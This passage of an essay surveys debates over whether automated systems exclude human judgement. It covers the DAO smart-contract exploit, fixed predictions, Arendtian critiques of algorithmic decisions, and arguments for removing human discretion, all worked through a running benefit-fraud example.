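Smart contracts come closest to a deliberately eliminative design. These programs run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and transfer money automatically when certain conditions are met. Many enthusiasts are drawn to them because no single party can stop or alter them unless the code provides for it.

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In spring 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million. Investors were to vote on which projects to support, and the fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. As a human check, volunteers called curators had to approve a project's address before the fund could pay it. But investors could also leave by splitting off their share into a new fund,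 and this did not depend on the curators in the same way.

On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the splitting function. The contract sent out a member's ether before reducing the balance on record. Suppose the attacker had a balance of 100 ether. The contract sent 100, but before it recorded a balance of zero, the attacker's program repeated the request. The record still showed 100, so the contract sent another 100, and so on. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a separate fund. The code had permitted every step, and an anonymous letter, possibly a hoax, claimed the money on that ground.

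The rules of the new fund kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response. Some participants used the same flaw to move much of the remaining money to safety. Developers planned to freeze the attacker's ether, but dropped the idea when researchers found that it would expose the network to a different attack. They then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that transferred the DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. The record of the theft stayed on the ledger, but the new software overrode the balances that resulted from it. A minority rejected the change on principle and kept running the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the theft has not been reversed.

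Elimination was therefore incomplete even in a system built to run without people. Within five weeks, people decided that the outcome was wrong and reversed it. The reversal required developers to write new software and the operators of most of the network's computing power to run it, and they acted when a large share of all existing ether was at stake. An investor could not have obtained it by pointing out the flaw and asking for a refund.

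In November 2017 a user triggered a flaw in shared wallet software and froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. The owners had also done nothing wrong, but this time a proposal to release the money through another change to the network failed to win enough support. So people can still exercise judgement from outside the contract, but only if those with power over the platform care enough to intervene. Someone who loses a few hundred pounds to a similar bug has little hope of persuading them.

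Going to court may not help much. Diver notes that the parties to a smart contract may be identified only by anonymous keys, and that a court would act after the code had done its damage. Adding pauses and outside checks might remove the reason for using a smart contract, and Diver would accept that outcome.

### Predictions that nobody can change

A model can also shut people out without anyone intending it. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls a prediction "fixed" if nothing the person could do would change it.

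Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for a past default and one point for having no savings, and refuses anyone with two points or more. In symbols, it refuses if 2 × (past default) + (no savings) ≥ 2, where each bracketed condition is 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Past default | No savings | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Approved |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Refused |
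| 1 | 1 | 3 | Refused |

An applicant with a past default and no savings can open a savings account and lower her score from 3 to 2, but the lender still refuses her. She can't undo the default, so the lender will refuse her whatever she does. Savings never change the result for anyone, although an applicant who read the formula would probably think they did.

Kothari and colleagues test for this by listing the combinations of features that a person could reach, called the reachable set, and running the model on each. If any combination leads to approval, the person has recourse. If none does, the prediction is fixed, provided the list is complete; otherwise the test is inconclusive. Many existing tools for suggesting recourse may recommend an impossible change, or find nothing and leave it unclear whether recourse exists.

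In an invented example, Kothari and colleagues describe loan applicants by two features: whether they have applied before, and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. Of 42 people with both features, 27 would fail to repay and 15 would repay. The most accurate model refuses all 42, and none of them can do anything about it. The lender does not want to exclude the 15 who would repay, but choosing a model on accuracy alone would exclude them.

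The test checks one person at a time, so it can miss types of applicant that are not yet in the data. In 2025 Connor Lawless and colleagues proposed searching for "confined regions", groups of possible applicants who would all receive fixed predictions. In the lender's rule, everyone with a past default forms such a region, and an auditor could find it before any of them applied.

Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. Kothari and colleagues want them in content moderation, so that people can't get harmful posts through by making superficial changes. They also warn that their audit can reveal harm but can't certify that a model is safe, because a change that is possible in principle may be impossible for a particular person.

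A fixed prediction removes recourse, but not necessarily contestation. If the default belongs to another woman with the same name, the applicant can ask the lender to correct the record. Her score then falls from 3 to 1, and the lender approves her. If the default is hers but happened while she was in hospital, the record has no error to correct. She needs someone who can set the rule aside, and a lender that uses this formula may or may not have such a person.

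### A judgement before every action

In *LERA*, a January 2026 proposal, Liu tries to make it impossible by design to exclude human judgement. Liu argues that most automated systems act unless someone intervenes, so people can skip human review when they are busy. Under LERA, the system can do nothing until it receives a judgement that it may act.

The design has two parts. One forms the judgement but cannot act on it. The other is a gate that every action must pass through, and it stays closed until it receives a valid signal from the first part. Liu compares it to a circuit breaker, since no current flows until someone closes the switch. Liu accepts that this will slow systems down, but considers the delay worthwhile where actions are irreversible.

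LERA would have prevented the overnight stop to the cleaner's payment. It is less clear how it would apply to the rest of the benefit system, because the agency has to decide which actions need a judgement. If the agency required one before stopping a payment, claimants would keep their money until an official decided otherwise. Requiring one before making a payment would force 100,000 people to wait every month for someone to approve their income, and they could go without food in the meantime.

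Liu also leaves open who should judge and whether they judge well. The gate can require a signal, but it can't detect whether the person giving it has considered the decision. LERA is so far only a proposed architecture, with no results from a working system, and it addresses only some of the five obstacles. It adds a pause and a point at which someone can exercise authority, but it gives the cleaner no way to submit her payslips.

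### Switching it off from outside

One objection to the concept of eliminative design is that people can switch off or amend any system from outside. Ministers can suspend the benefit software, a court can order the agency to pay, and people have altered even Ethereum's ledger. If so, no design completely excludes human judgement, and calling one eliminative is an exaggeration.

The objection is literally correct, but it relies on people who can act on the system as a whole, and the cleaner can't. A minister who suspended the software would be responding to thousands of complaints or a bad headline, probably months after the cleaner's rent was due. Suspending it would not restore her March payment unless somebody also went back through the old cases. An eliminative design is better understood as one that leaves no point where judgement about a particular person can change that person's outcome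 in time to matter. By that definition, the system is just as eliminative for her even though it can be switched off.

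## The view that automation as such displaces judgement and plurality

Most critics of eliminative design would be satisfied if an official had the cleaner's payslips, a few days to look at them and the power to lift the stop. Some philosophers who draw on Hannah Arendt think that automation would still displace judgement and plurality, and that no design feature could restore them.

Suppose six caseworkers met every Monday to discuss difficult claims before the agency bought its software. One week somebody pointed out that several people they had suspected of fraud had only changed jobs, and after some argument they stopped treating a jump in income as suspicious. The agency then replaces the meeting with a ranked list of flagged files. Each caseworker works through a share of the list, hears the claimants and overrules mistakes, as in the first version of the benefit system. The cleaner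 still gets her money, but the caseworkers no longer meet to discuss what the agency should treat as suspicious.

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), a recent version of this view, argues that characteristics of AI systems themselves damage institutions. One such characteristic is that the systems let people hand over tasks that require wisdom and skill, which erodes the expertise that institutions have built up.

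### Arendt's terms

Arendt fled Germany in 1933 and became known for her study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she thought total domination aimed to reduce people to interchangeable bundles of reactions. Nobody in this debate considers benefit software as grave as total domination, but this background explains why she cared so much about people being different from one another and hard to predict.

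In *The Human Condition*, Arendt uses "plurality" to mean that people are equal, so they can understand each other, and also distinct, so they have reason to talk. Each person sees their shared world from a different place, and they trust that it is real because they can tell that they are all looking at the same thing. For Arendt, that common world ends "when it is seen only under one aspect". A caseworker who used to run a payroll office and one who used to clean offices would notice different things in the cleaner's file, but the software shows them both the same figure, 0.83.

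Natality is the capacity to begin something new, which Arendt thinks people have because each came into the world as a newcomer. A new beginning can't be expected from what happened before it, and Arendt writes that it always happens "against the overwhelming odds of statistical laws". She distrusted the use of statistics to understand politics because an unusual act appears in a table of averages only as a deviation.

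Her idea of judgement is harder to define, because she died before writing the book she had planned on it. Zerilli's *Imagination and Judgment in the Thought of Hannah Arendt* explains it with an example from Arendt's lectures on Kant. People call a rose beautiful because they have looked at it, not because they have worked it out from a rule that all roses are beautiful. In politics, judging also means considering how a matter looks to people who are absent. This involves imagining oneself in their positions while still thinking for oneself, which Arendt distinguishes in "Truth and Politics" from both empathy and "counting noses". An official deciding the cleaner's case would consider how it looks to her, to her landlord and to a taxpayer, and then reach a view that might match none of theirs.

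Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". In a 1969 essay in The New York Review of Books, she wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy "there is nobody left with whom one could argue", and called the result "a tyranny without a tyrant". The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013) quotes a passage from *On Violence* in which she adds that no one remains "who could even be asked to answer for what is being done". This description fits the clerk who can see the stop on a screen but can't lift it well. But Arendt was writing about offices staffed by people, which is a problem for the view that automation itself is to blame.

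### From past data to a difference in kind

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, Lisa Herzog uses the concepts of plurality, natality and judgement to criticise algorithmic decisions. Her criticism is meant to hold even if engineers had dealt with bias, discrimination and unfairness.

Herzog starts from encounters in which people can meet as equals, exchange arguments and reach a joint decision, which sometimes leads to something none of them had planned. Herzog calls these "Arendtian practices" and finds them well outside parliaments, among colleagues, neighbours and parents at the same school. Book lovers who get talking in a shop, for instance, might recommend novels to each other and end up founding a book club.

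A recommendation algorithm also suggests books, but it does so by comparing one set of data points, such as age, location and past purchases, with other sets. More data would make the suggestions fit better, but Herzog argues that it would only sort the reader into finer categories. In Arendt's terms, it would describe more fully *what* the reader is, but still not *who* the reader is.

An algorithm trained on past data relies on past correlations continuing. If graduates of one university did well at a firm, its hiring software will favour later graduates of that university. Engineers can correct the data for past injustice, but Herzog thinks some situations call for an entirely new approach. One example is the treatment of drug addiction, which people saw as purely a medical problem until some began to take patients' social circumstances into account. Herzog argues that algorithms "might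 be able to find new means but cannot find new ends", so no algorithm could have started that change.

Finally, people can try to persuade one another, but Herzog sees no sense in trying to persuade an algorithm. Anyone who wants a different result can only try to manipulate the algorithm by guessing which inputs would produce that result.

Herzog concludes that the two ways of deciding are diametrically opposed, so a more accurate model is no closer to a shared decision than a less accurate one. The Monday meeting supports this conclusion. The benefit model learned from investigators' past rulings, so it could learn to ignore a jump in income only after people had changed their minds and started ruling differently. The caseworkers had also learned from past cases, but they could examine what they had learned and decide it was wrong.

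### Which decisions the argument covers

Herzog accepts automating repetitive tasks that rest on settled knowledge. Algorithms suit games, where the rules are complete and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. They are unsuited to much of social work, because the worker and the client may have to find out together what the help should achieve, and something in the client's life may fit no heading on the questionnaire.

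Herzog takes a position between these extremes, starting from the legal scholar Danielle Citron's distinction between rules, which fix an outcome in advance, and standards, which leave the decision-maker some discretion. Citron would not automate decisions that call for standards. Herzog agrees but asks what the alternative is, because an official with discretion may use it for private gain. A varied group of people talking face to face may do better than either the official or the machine. Herzog's reasons against automation are all *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons, such as the need for speed in an emergency, can outweigh them.

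On this account, the agency can safely let a computer check an income against the £1,500 limit. Whether two wage entries describe the same wages is a question of fact, so it hardly needs debate among equals either. But deciding what counts as a good reason for not reporting a rise in income, or whether to score poor people for fraud at all, does require judgement. The argument therefore helps most with the claimants' association's complaint and least with the error that cost the cleaner her March payment.

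Herzog also worries that decisions to automate may each seem harmless but together leave few places where people still decide things with one another. Herzog calls this "algorithm creep" and doesn't expect it to affect executives. Staff in the middle and lower ranks, and people who depend on overstretched public services, are more likely to lose these opportunities.

A stricter reading of Arendt would protect much less. She thought that providing for the necessities of life had once belonged to the household, and that its spread into public affairs had damaged politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have attacked this view. *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (Ohly, 2024) applies her categories to taxation. Deciding in parliament how to distribute tax money is action in Arendt's sense, but handing it out is not. If so, paying an income supplement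 was always administration, and automating it removes nothing political. Herzog needs the looser reading, in which people can act together at work as well as in politics, and concedes that it may be more optimistic than Arendt was. The looser reading seems to me to describe offices better, but it owes as much to Arendt's interpreters as to Arendt.

### Systems that people cannot follow

John Danaher's argument does not depend on Arendt. "Algocracy", as Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word, is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people deal with information, with officials and with one another. Danaher intends the word to be neutral. The threat comes from combining it with a view about legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people:

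1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space. Workers know what the system is for, but they can't find items without its guidance. Danaher thinks something similar could happen in government, and that knowing a system's general purpose would not be enough there. A tax authority that treats citizens as moral equals has to let them examine the factors that led it to investigate them.

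Danaher thinks human review doesn't solve the problem. If the model is too complex to interpret, the reviewer can't challenge its decisions. If experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, and an educated elite rules instead of the algorithm. Danaher also considers drugs or implants that improve people's reasoning, using surveillance technology to monitor the authorities, and giving everyone an algorithm of their own. None of these seems sufficient alone, although some combination might be.

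Danaher's argument is more a forecast than a claim about automation as such. Danaher accepts that understandable systems may be possible in principle, but expects secrecy, machine learning and complex interactions between programs to make them rare. Some automated systems are easy for anyone to follow, such as a lender's two-line points formula. Danaher also doubts that people should simply resist algocracy, because its benefits, such as helping understaffed tax agencies find evasion, have to be weighed against the loss of participation.

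In Elden's account of language models, oversight persists but no distinct moment of responsible judgement remains. Better understanding would not repair this loss. At the benefit agency, one model might summarise the cleaner's file and another draft a letter refusing her claim, with reasons. An official rewords the second paragraph and signs, and a manager checks one letter in 20. The official is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing happens without the signature. But neither the official nor the manager could tell the cleaner when somebody decided that she was not entitled.

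The agency could restore that moment by requiring the official to write down a decision before seeing the draft. This counts against the claim that no design feature can help, although the extra step would use up much of the time the drafting was meant to save.

### Bureaucracies made of people

Human officials also follow rules, rely on precedent and sort people into categories. Arendt found rule by nobody in offices that had almost no computers, so it is odd to blame computers for it. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* treats machine learning as similar in function to older bureaucratic methods of classification, although the people behind it are much harder to see. Ghins (2025), in *Arendt's Critique of Sovereignty*, argues that people must turn a practice into predictable behaviour before anyone can automate it. By that reasoning, an agency that can replace its caseworkers with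 a model has probably already stopped letting them use their judgement.

Herzog persuasively answers that bureaucracies never fully controlled their staff. Supervising complicated work is difficult and expensive, so managers had to leave people some freedom, and even strictly run factories had canteens and union meetings. Colleagues could use these opportunities to question what they were doing as well as how to do it. Software can remove such opportunities, as it has in warehouses where it determines a worker's every movement.

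But this answer makes the difference one of degree, in how complete the control is. If judgement survived in the old offices because control was incomplete, it can survive alongside software too, because managers can still leave gaps. The agency could keep both the ranked list and the Monday meeting. Schmitz and Bryson's point about lost responsibility also applies, because the agency chose to cancel the meeting and the software did not require it.

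### Advice, and arguments about the system

A system that only advises may leave judgement to people, as Valencia's contract alerts seem to do. Longo's *Algorithmically mediated judgment* (2025) uses Arendt to reject the common view that algorithms undermine or eliminate human judgement. Writing about social media, Longo argues that algorithms mediate people's relations with the world, and that judgements emerge from those relations.

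Herzog allows for fruitful collaboration of this kind but warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments are needed to establish how often that happens. Even without automation bias, advice affects which cases people judge. At a threshold of 0.8, the agency's officials consider 1,780 claimants and never see the other 98,220. They may judge every file they see well and still not know what the model misses.

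People can also deliberate about whether and how to use a system without deciding individual cases themselves. A parliament could debate whether to score claimants for fraud, and citizens could argue over the threshold, while the software handled individual files. Plurality would then move from individual decisions to the rule, where Ohly's reading of Arendt already places it. Herzog can hardly object to this in principle, having argued that people must decide together which decisions to hand over.

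Those people may not know enough to notice such problems. The caseworkers spotted the problem with job changes because they had read the files and talked to the claimants. A committee that sees only monthly totals has the statistics Arendt distrusted, in which the cleaner's case is at most a small deviation. The agency could have a panel decide a few hundred files by hand each year and report what it noticed. The reports would inform the debate, but the exercise would not help claimants whose files the panel had not decided.

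### Language models that weigh reasons

Herzog's 2021 argument relied on the fact that AI's achievements were then confined to particular domains. One example was an IBM recipe program that could combine flavours in new ways but could not realise that the guests were in no mood for experiments and that the host should order pizza and talk through their relationship problems.

A current language model could suggest the pizza, and if asked what was wrong with the fraud programme, it might well propose a different goal. The claim that machines can't find new ends therefore looks much weaker. Such models can also take in facts that no programmer provided a field for, so the premise that machines only apply fixed categories no longer holds in general. Ohly cites ChatGPT's balanced, indecisive answers as a sign that it can't settle on an opinion, but that evidence is also out of date, because models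 can now firmly take one side.

Arendtians have a reply that doesn't depend on what models can't do. For Arendt, judging means considering different standpoints from a place of one's own among the people concerned. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can describe more standpoints than any official could, but it has no such place. It can argue the cleaner's side in one conversation and the agency's in another at the same time. Ohly similarly argues that a language model develops different profiles for different users, and that none of them is the model itself.

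The other part of the reply is about answering for a decision. Herzog quotes Arendt on "holding oneself and everyone else responsible and answerable" for what they think and teach. An official who refuses the cleaner's claim can be called to a hearing, made to explain the refusal to her face and shown to be wrong in front of colleagues. The official is also her fellow citizen and may need the supplement one day. A model can weigh her reasons and write a better letter, but it is not a fellow citizen who can be made to answer to her. Becker (2026) argues in *Truth, text, and technology* that language models pose a related danger to institutions because they disrupt a relationship between citizens and institutions that depends on texts having authors.

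With this reply, the critics can drop the claim that machines decide badly and argue only that even a good decision from a machine lacks something that a decision among equals has. The cleaner might not miss it, though. If she had to choose between a correct answer tonight from a model and a wrong one in three weeks from an answerable official, she would presumably choose the correct one so that she could pay her rent.

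It also leaves room for a compromise. If somebody only has to answer for the decision, a named official could adopt the model's reasoning and defend it, much as ministers answer for decisions their departments made without them. Arendt's standard would also require the official to be open to persuasion by the cleaner and willing to reject the draft, which means forming a view of the case first. Forming that view would take up time that the agency bought the software to save.

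## The case for removing human discretion

Supporters of automation want agencies to compare software with the officials they actually employ. Critics tend to picture an official who would listen to the cleaner, but she might get one who distrusts people with foreign surnames, expects a favour, or won't reach her file until June. Supporters therefore argue that people are often better off if no official has discretion over their case.

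### What discretion can cost

Suppose two claimants with the same wages and employer give the same excuse for reporting a rise in income late. One official accepts the excuse and another rejects it. At least one official is wrong, but neither claimant can tell, because each sees only one decision. This unwanted variation is called noise. Software that applies a fixed rule to the same inputs gives both claimants the same answer. A language model is less consistent, because it may give different answers to two letters that state the same facts in different words.

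Officials doing the same job can reach very different decisions. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a 2011 study of judges who decided disability benefit claims at one office of the US Social Security Administration. Among the fifteen most active judges, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Unless some judges received far stronger claims than others, an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge got the file. Coglianese also mentions signs of racial disparities in these awards. A model trained on prejudiced decisions can reproduce the prejudice, but Coglianese expects adjusting a model to be easier than ridding officials of biases they may not know they have.

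Fast decisions matter most to people without savings, whose rent is due whether or not an official has reached their file. In some government programmes, people can wait years for a decision, as Coglianese notes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

Officials can also take bribes or favour their relatives. Coglianese thinks software poses no risk of corruption as long as its designers answer to the public and its objectives follow the law. Those conditions are important because influencing the person who writes the rule can affect all 100,000 claims, whereas bribing a caseworker gets only one approved. However, an auditor has far fewer rule-writers than caseworkers to watch.

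Finally, a legislature may want to bind its officials, so that an income supplement it votes for is paid on the same terms in every town, even where local staff think it too generous. Software can hold officials to the rule, much as a smart contract holds its parties to a deal. Coglianese adds that designers need a precisely stated objective, which could push legislatures to write clearer laws. But if the law stays vague, programmers have to decide what it means, as they did when they chose to add up all recorded wages.

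### The aims of administrative law

Administrative law governs how public agencies use their powers. According to Coglianese, its long-standing aims in the United States are to keep agencies democratically accountable and to make them act on sound expertise. Many of its rules exist because officials with discretion may fail to meet one or the other of these aims. Coglianese therefore sees a responsibly automated state as fulfilling them. To automate responsibly, an agency would have to consider the main design options, show that the system performs at least as well as the process it replaces, and keep auditing it.

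Agencies are also legally expected to give reasons, which is difficult when they use an opaque model. Coglianese compares such a model to a thermometer. An agency that fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. The comparison is good where the reading can be checked independently. The benefit agency can check its fraud model only against investigators' past rulings, and those rulings may be what claimants object to.

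Coglianese concedes that an automated state could be fairer and more accurate than the present one and still lack empathy. People facing serious decisions want someone to listen to them and acknowledge their situation. The US Supreme Court's main test of fair procedure covers the interests at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, but almost entirely leaves out this need. Coglianese still opposes a right to a human decision, because it would preserve all the flaws of human decisions for the sake of empathy. Courts could instead develop a right to human empathy. By one estimate Coglianese quotes, federal employees spend only about 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, so automation could free many hours for this contact.

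The cleaner may already have what this right would give her, a sympathetic clerk with no power to help. The agency might also use the money it saves to dismiss the clerk.

### Queen Oona and the sage

Danaher argued that people can't understand algorithmic systems, and that this threatens the legitimacy of governments that rely on them. *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions* (Chomanski 2022) first responds that legitimacy comes in degrees. A procedure that people can't understand is presumably less legitimate, but other considerations may make up for this.

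Chomanski then tells several stories about Queen Oona, who is trying someone for a serious crime. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence and accurately explains her verdict. A more realistic Oona wants to please the nobles, and is harsher when her polo team has lost or the defendant is unattractive. Some of these failings are based on research on real judges, including a study in which juvenile court judges passed harsher sentences after their local football team unexpectedly lost.

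Next, Oona gets advice from a sage who estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage's advice than without it, so Chomanski thinks the defendant should welcome the sage. With experience, Oona develops a skill she can't put into words, and becomes even more accurate. Chomanski expects people to accept her verdicts even though she can't always explain them.

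In the last story, the auditors find that the sage is more accurate alone than with Oona, as in experiments where people's overrides made a tool's results worse. Oona therefore defers to the sage whenever the two disagree. She is now as accurate as the skilled Oona and explains no less. Chomanski concludes that anyone who accepts the skilled queen should also accept the one who defers, and by analogy an official who defers to a more accurate model.

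Removing judges' discretion may not reduce transparency much, because the reasons judges give can differ from how they actually decide. Chomanski describes a study of bail hearings in which judges said they considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

The two queens also differ in whether a defendant can challenge their decisions. A defendant can show the skilled Oona new evidence and ask her to reconsider, even if she can't fully explain her first view. If Oona always defers to the sage, there is no point in asking her, and the sage doesn't give reasons or answer objections. Greater accuracy also doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

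Chomanski concedes that an algorithm excludes people if they need training they can't afford to understand it. Similarly, if a city had to consult its residents before changing a law but held the meeting somewhere they could reach only by helicopter, everyone would be free to attend, but the poor couldn't afford to. Disadvantaged groups are often the subjects of these algorithms and are the least able to pay for the training.

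Chomanski answers that most voters don't know how their government makes decisions anyway, because one vote changes so little that finding out is rarely worth the effort. On this view, they have little to lose from algorithms, and the results should count for more. This may be true of voters in general, but the cleaner has a strong reason to find out why her money stopped.

### A right to the better decision

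The law could respond to unease about automated decisions by giving people a right to a human one, and European data protection law already contains a version of this right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications for such a right: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals, and that automation has harmful effects on society. Huq finds that none supports a general right. The analysis covers decisions made in large numbers and for which enough past data exist, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail, but leaves out many matters that courts settle at trial.

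Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a fraud model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent, and so on for other scores. The benefit agency's model would not be calibrated if its scores were read as probabilities, because only 45% of the people it scores above 0.8 are cheating. Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality.

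Huq's reasoning is an example of what lawyers now call the better decision argument. Objections that machines are biased, opaque or undignified each appeal to a standard that human officials often fail to meet too. They therefore support a claim to whichever decision, human or automated, meets the standard better, and which one does depends on what the technology can do. People also remain involved in automated decisions, since someone chose the data, the target and the threshold. For Huq, the dispute is about timing, specifically whether a person must exercise judgement after the system has dealt with a particular case.

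Coglianese endorses this argument in The Regulatory Review and quotes Huq's answer to the objection about dignity, which is that a claimant might find a machine less humiliating than an official. With an official, she may have to listen to a powerful stranger discuss her faults, and the official may dislike her. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better.

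Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who then decided where to dig had a far lower hit rate. Flint is an unusually favourable example for this argument, though, because a crew can dig up a pipe and see whether the model was right.

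Huq also recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. On the better decision argument, the proper remedy is a more reliable background check. That would protect later applicants, but Taylor also needed someone to correct her record.

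A right of appeal could help her, but Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. Wealthy parents might persuade fallible reviewers to raise grades that were rightly low. In the benefit example, suppose 100 of the 980 honest people flagged appeal and win. If 240 of the 800 cheats also appeal and half of them fool the official, the appeals correct 100 errors and create 120. The article therefore recommends reviewing the performance of the whole tool. But such a review would need individual appeals to reveal faults like the duplicate wages.

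### When a judge does not know what is right

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that both sides have overlooked normative uncertainty, or not knowing what one ought to do even when one knows the facts. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.

Supporters of human judges often argue that judges, unlike opaque models, can explain their decisions. They want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that produced it. A hypothetical case shows how a conscientious judge might be unable to give one. Turner sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control towards a crowded junction. She hacks into it and makes it swerve, knowing it will hit a cyclist, Primo, who later sues her.

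Under one legal theory, Primo should win because Turner used him as a mere means of saving others. Under another, Turner should win because acting to protect the public is a complete defence. The judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct. Each theory implies that ruling the other way, or for the wrong reason, would be an obvious and serious wrong. Since the judge has no stronger reason for either ruling, the judge can rationally flip a coin, and it comes up for Turner. Should the written opinion mention the coin?

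| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, because of the public defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, because of the public defence and a coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

An opinion that mentions the coin is a different ruling, and it is wrong under either theory because the case has a clear answer under both. A rational judge therefore leaves the coin out, so the published reasons are not the ones that settled the case, even though the judge was trying to do the right thing. Cox argues that the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one theory or breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss. If so, the demand for aligned explanations is no reason to prefer a human judge.

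The argument is weaker in routine cases. An official who restores the cleaner's payment because two entries record the same wages has no arbitrary choice to hide. Cox replies that even in an easy case, the explanation doesn't reveal which theory the official would follow in a harder one. But the cleaner can check the decision about her wages without knowing that.

Cox then uses normative uncertainty against the better decision argument, which assumes that people know what "better" means, or can just pick a standard and program it. Suppose the agency is 90% confident that an employer's mistake is not a "good reason" for failing to report income, and 10% confident that it is. If the agency programs the more likely view into its software, the software will refuse everyone with that excuse. But a wrong payment costs the agency a few hundred pounds, while a wrong refusal could make a claimant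 lose her home. If the first loss counts as 1 and the second as 20, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from paying and 0.1 × 20 = 2 from refusing, so the agency should pay, even though it thinks the claimant is probably not entitled.

An engineer could program this calculation too. Cox answers that rival theories may not share a scale for comparing 1 with 20, and nobody has a general solution. Cox sees promise in newer AI systems designed to treat their objective as uncertain and get input from people about it. Cox also suggests that judges could use language models to test their reasoning.

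For Cox, the important question is how much to settle at once, which the paper calls the "scope of choice". The argument doesn't show that people should make every decision. Designers of self-driving cars have to settle most questions in advance because there is no time for debate on the road. Courts, however, exist partly to face hard cases, which is a reason to decide those cases one at a time.

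### Accurate at what?

Most of the case for removing discretion relies on accuracy, but accuracy presupposes an agreed goal. With the threshold at 0.6, the benefit model wrongly flags 4,900 honest people and misses 600 cheats, making 5,500 errors. At 0.8, it makes 2,180 errors. A system that flagged nobody would make only 2,000, the fewest of the three. An agency that rejects that system must think missing a cheat is worse than flagging an honest person, and no accuracy figure can establish how much worse. Taking discretion away from caseworkers leaves this judgement with whoever sets the threshold.

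Automating a decision can also unintentionally change its goal. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) argues that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. A caseworker may be deciding whether the cleaner is legally entitled to the supplement, while the model predicts whether an investigator would rule against her. Even if the model's predictions are more accurate than the caseworker's decisions, that doesn't make the model better at deciding entitlement.

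A further risk of uniform rules is that one error can affect every similar case, though the error is also easier to correct once someone notices it. Suppose 600 claimants' employers change payroll company in March, and the software wrongly stops all 600 payments. If 20 officials had handled 30 cases each, and four of them had compared the wage entries carefully, 120 people would have kept their money. The conflicting results might also have led someone to ask why. However, once the agency finds the fault in the software, it can correct the rule and repay all 600 people together. With officials, it would have to retrain the other 16 and reopen their files.

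Even a rule without such a fault will have exceptions. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how much they account for the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. By those standards, an agency might reasonably use a score of 0.83 to decide whose file to read first, but not to stop someone's rent assistance.

### A state that is easier to check

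If uniform errors are dangerous until someone notices them, automation is safer when outsiders can look for errors easily. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes using AI to help them do this, as well as to make decisions. Caputo argues that US government has been caught in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Agencies need expertise to deal with complicated problems, but the more complicated their work becomes, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to oversee it. The procedures meant to help with oversight have become a burden. Officials recently took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change a single number in one air-quality standard.

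Caputo wants the state to be "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Agencies could use AI to process claims, and their overseers could use it to search large records for the assumptions a decision depends on. Courts, Congress and the public could then test the agency's trade-offs instead of only confirming that it kept the right paperwork. In the benefit example, a legislator could learn where the agency set its threshold and object to the number of honest people flagged.

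Three legal changes would support removing human discretion. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A significant update to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new procedure. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had properly audited its systems, rather than on its general expertise.

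Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic tools with current technology, but is unsure whether agencies and courts would use them well. The dossier might have helped the claimants' association discover that the software added up all recorded wages, including duplicates. An audit would be less certain to reveal the problem, because the model would pass if auditors tested it against the rulings of investigators who had also counted the duplicates as income.

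## The view that institutions, and not individual reviewers, must do the overseeing

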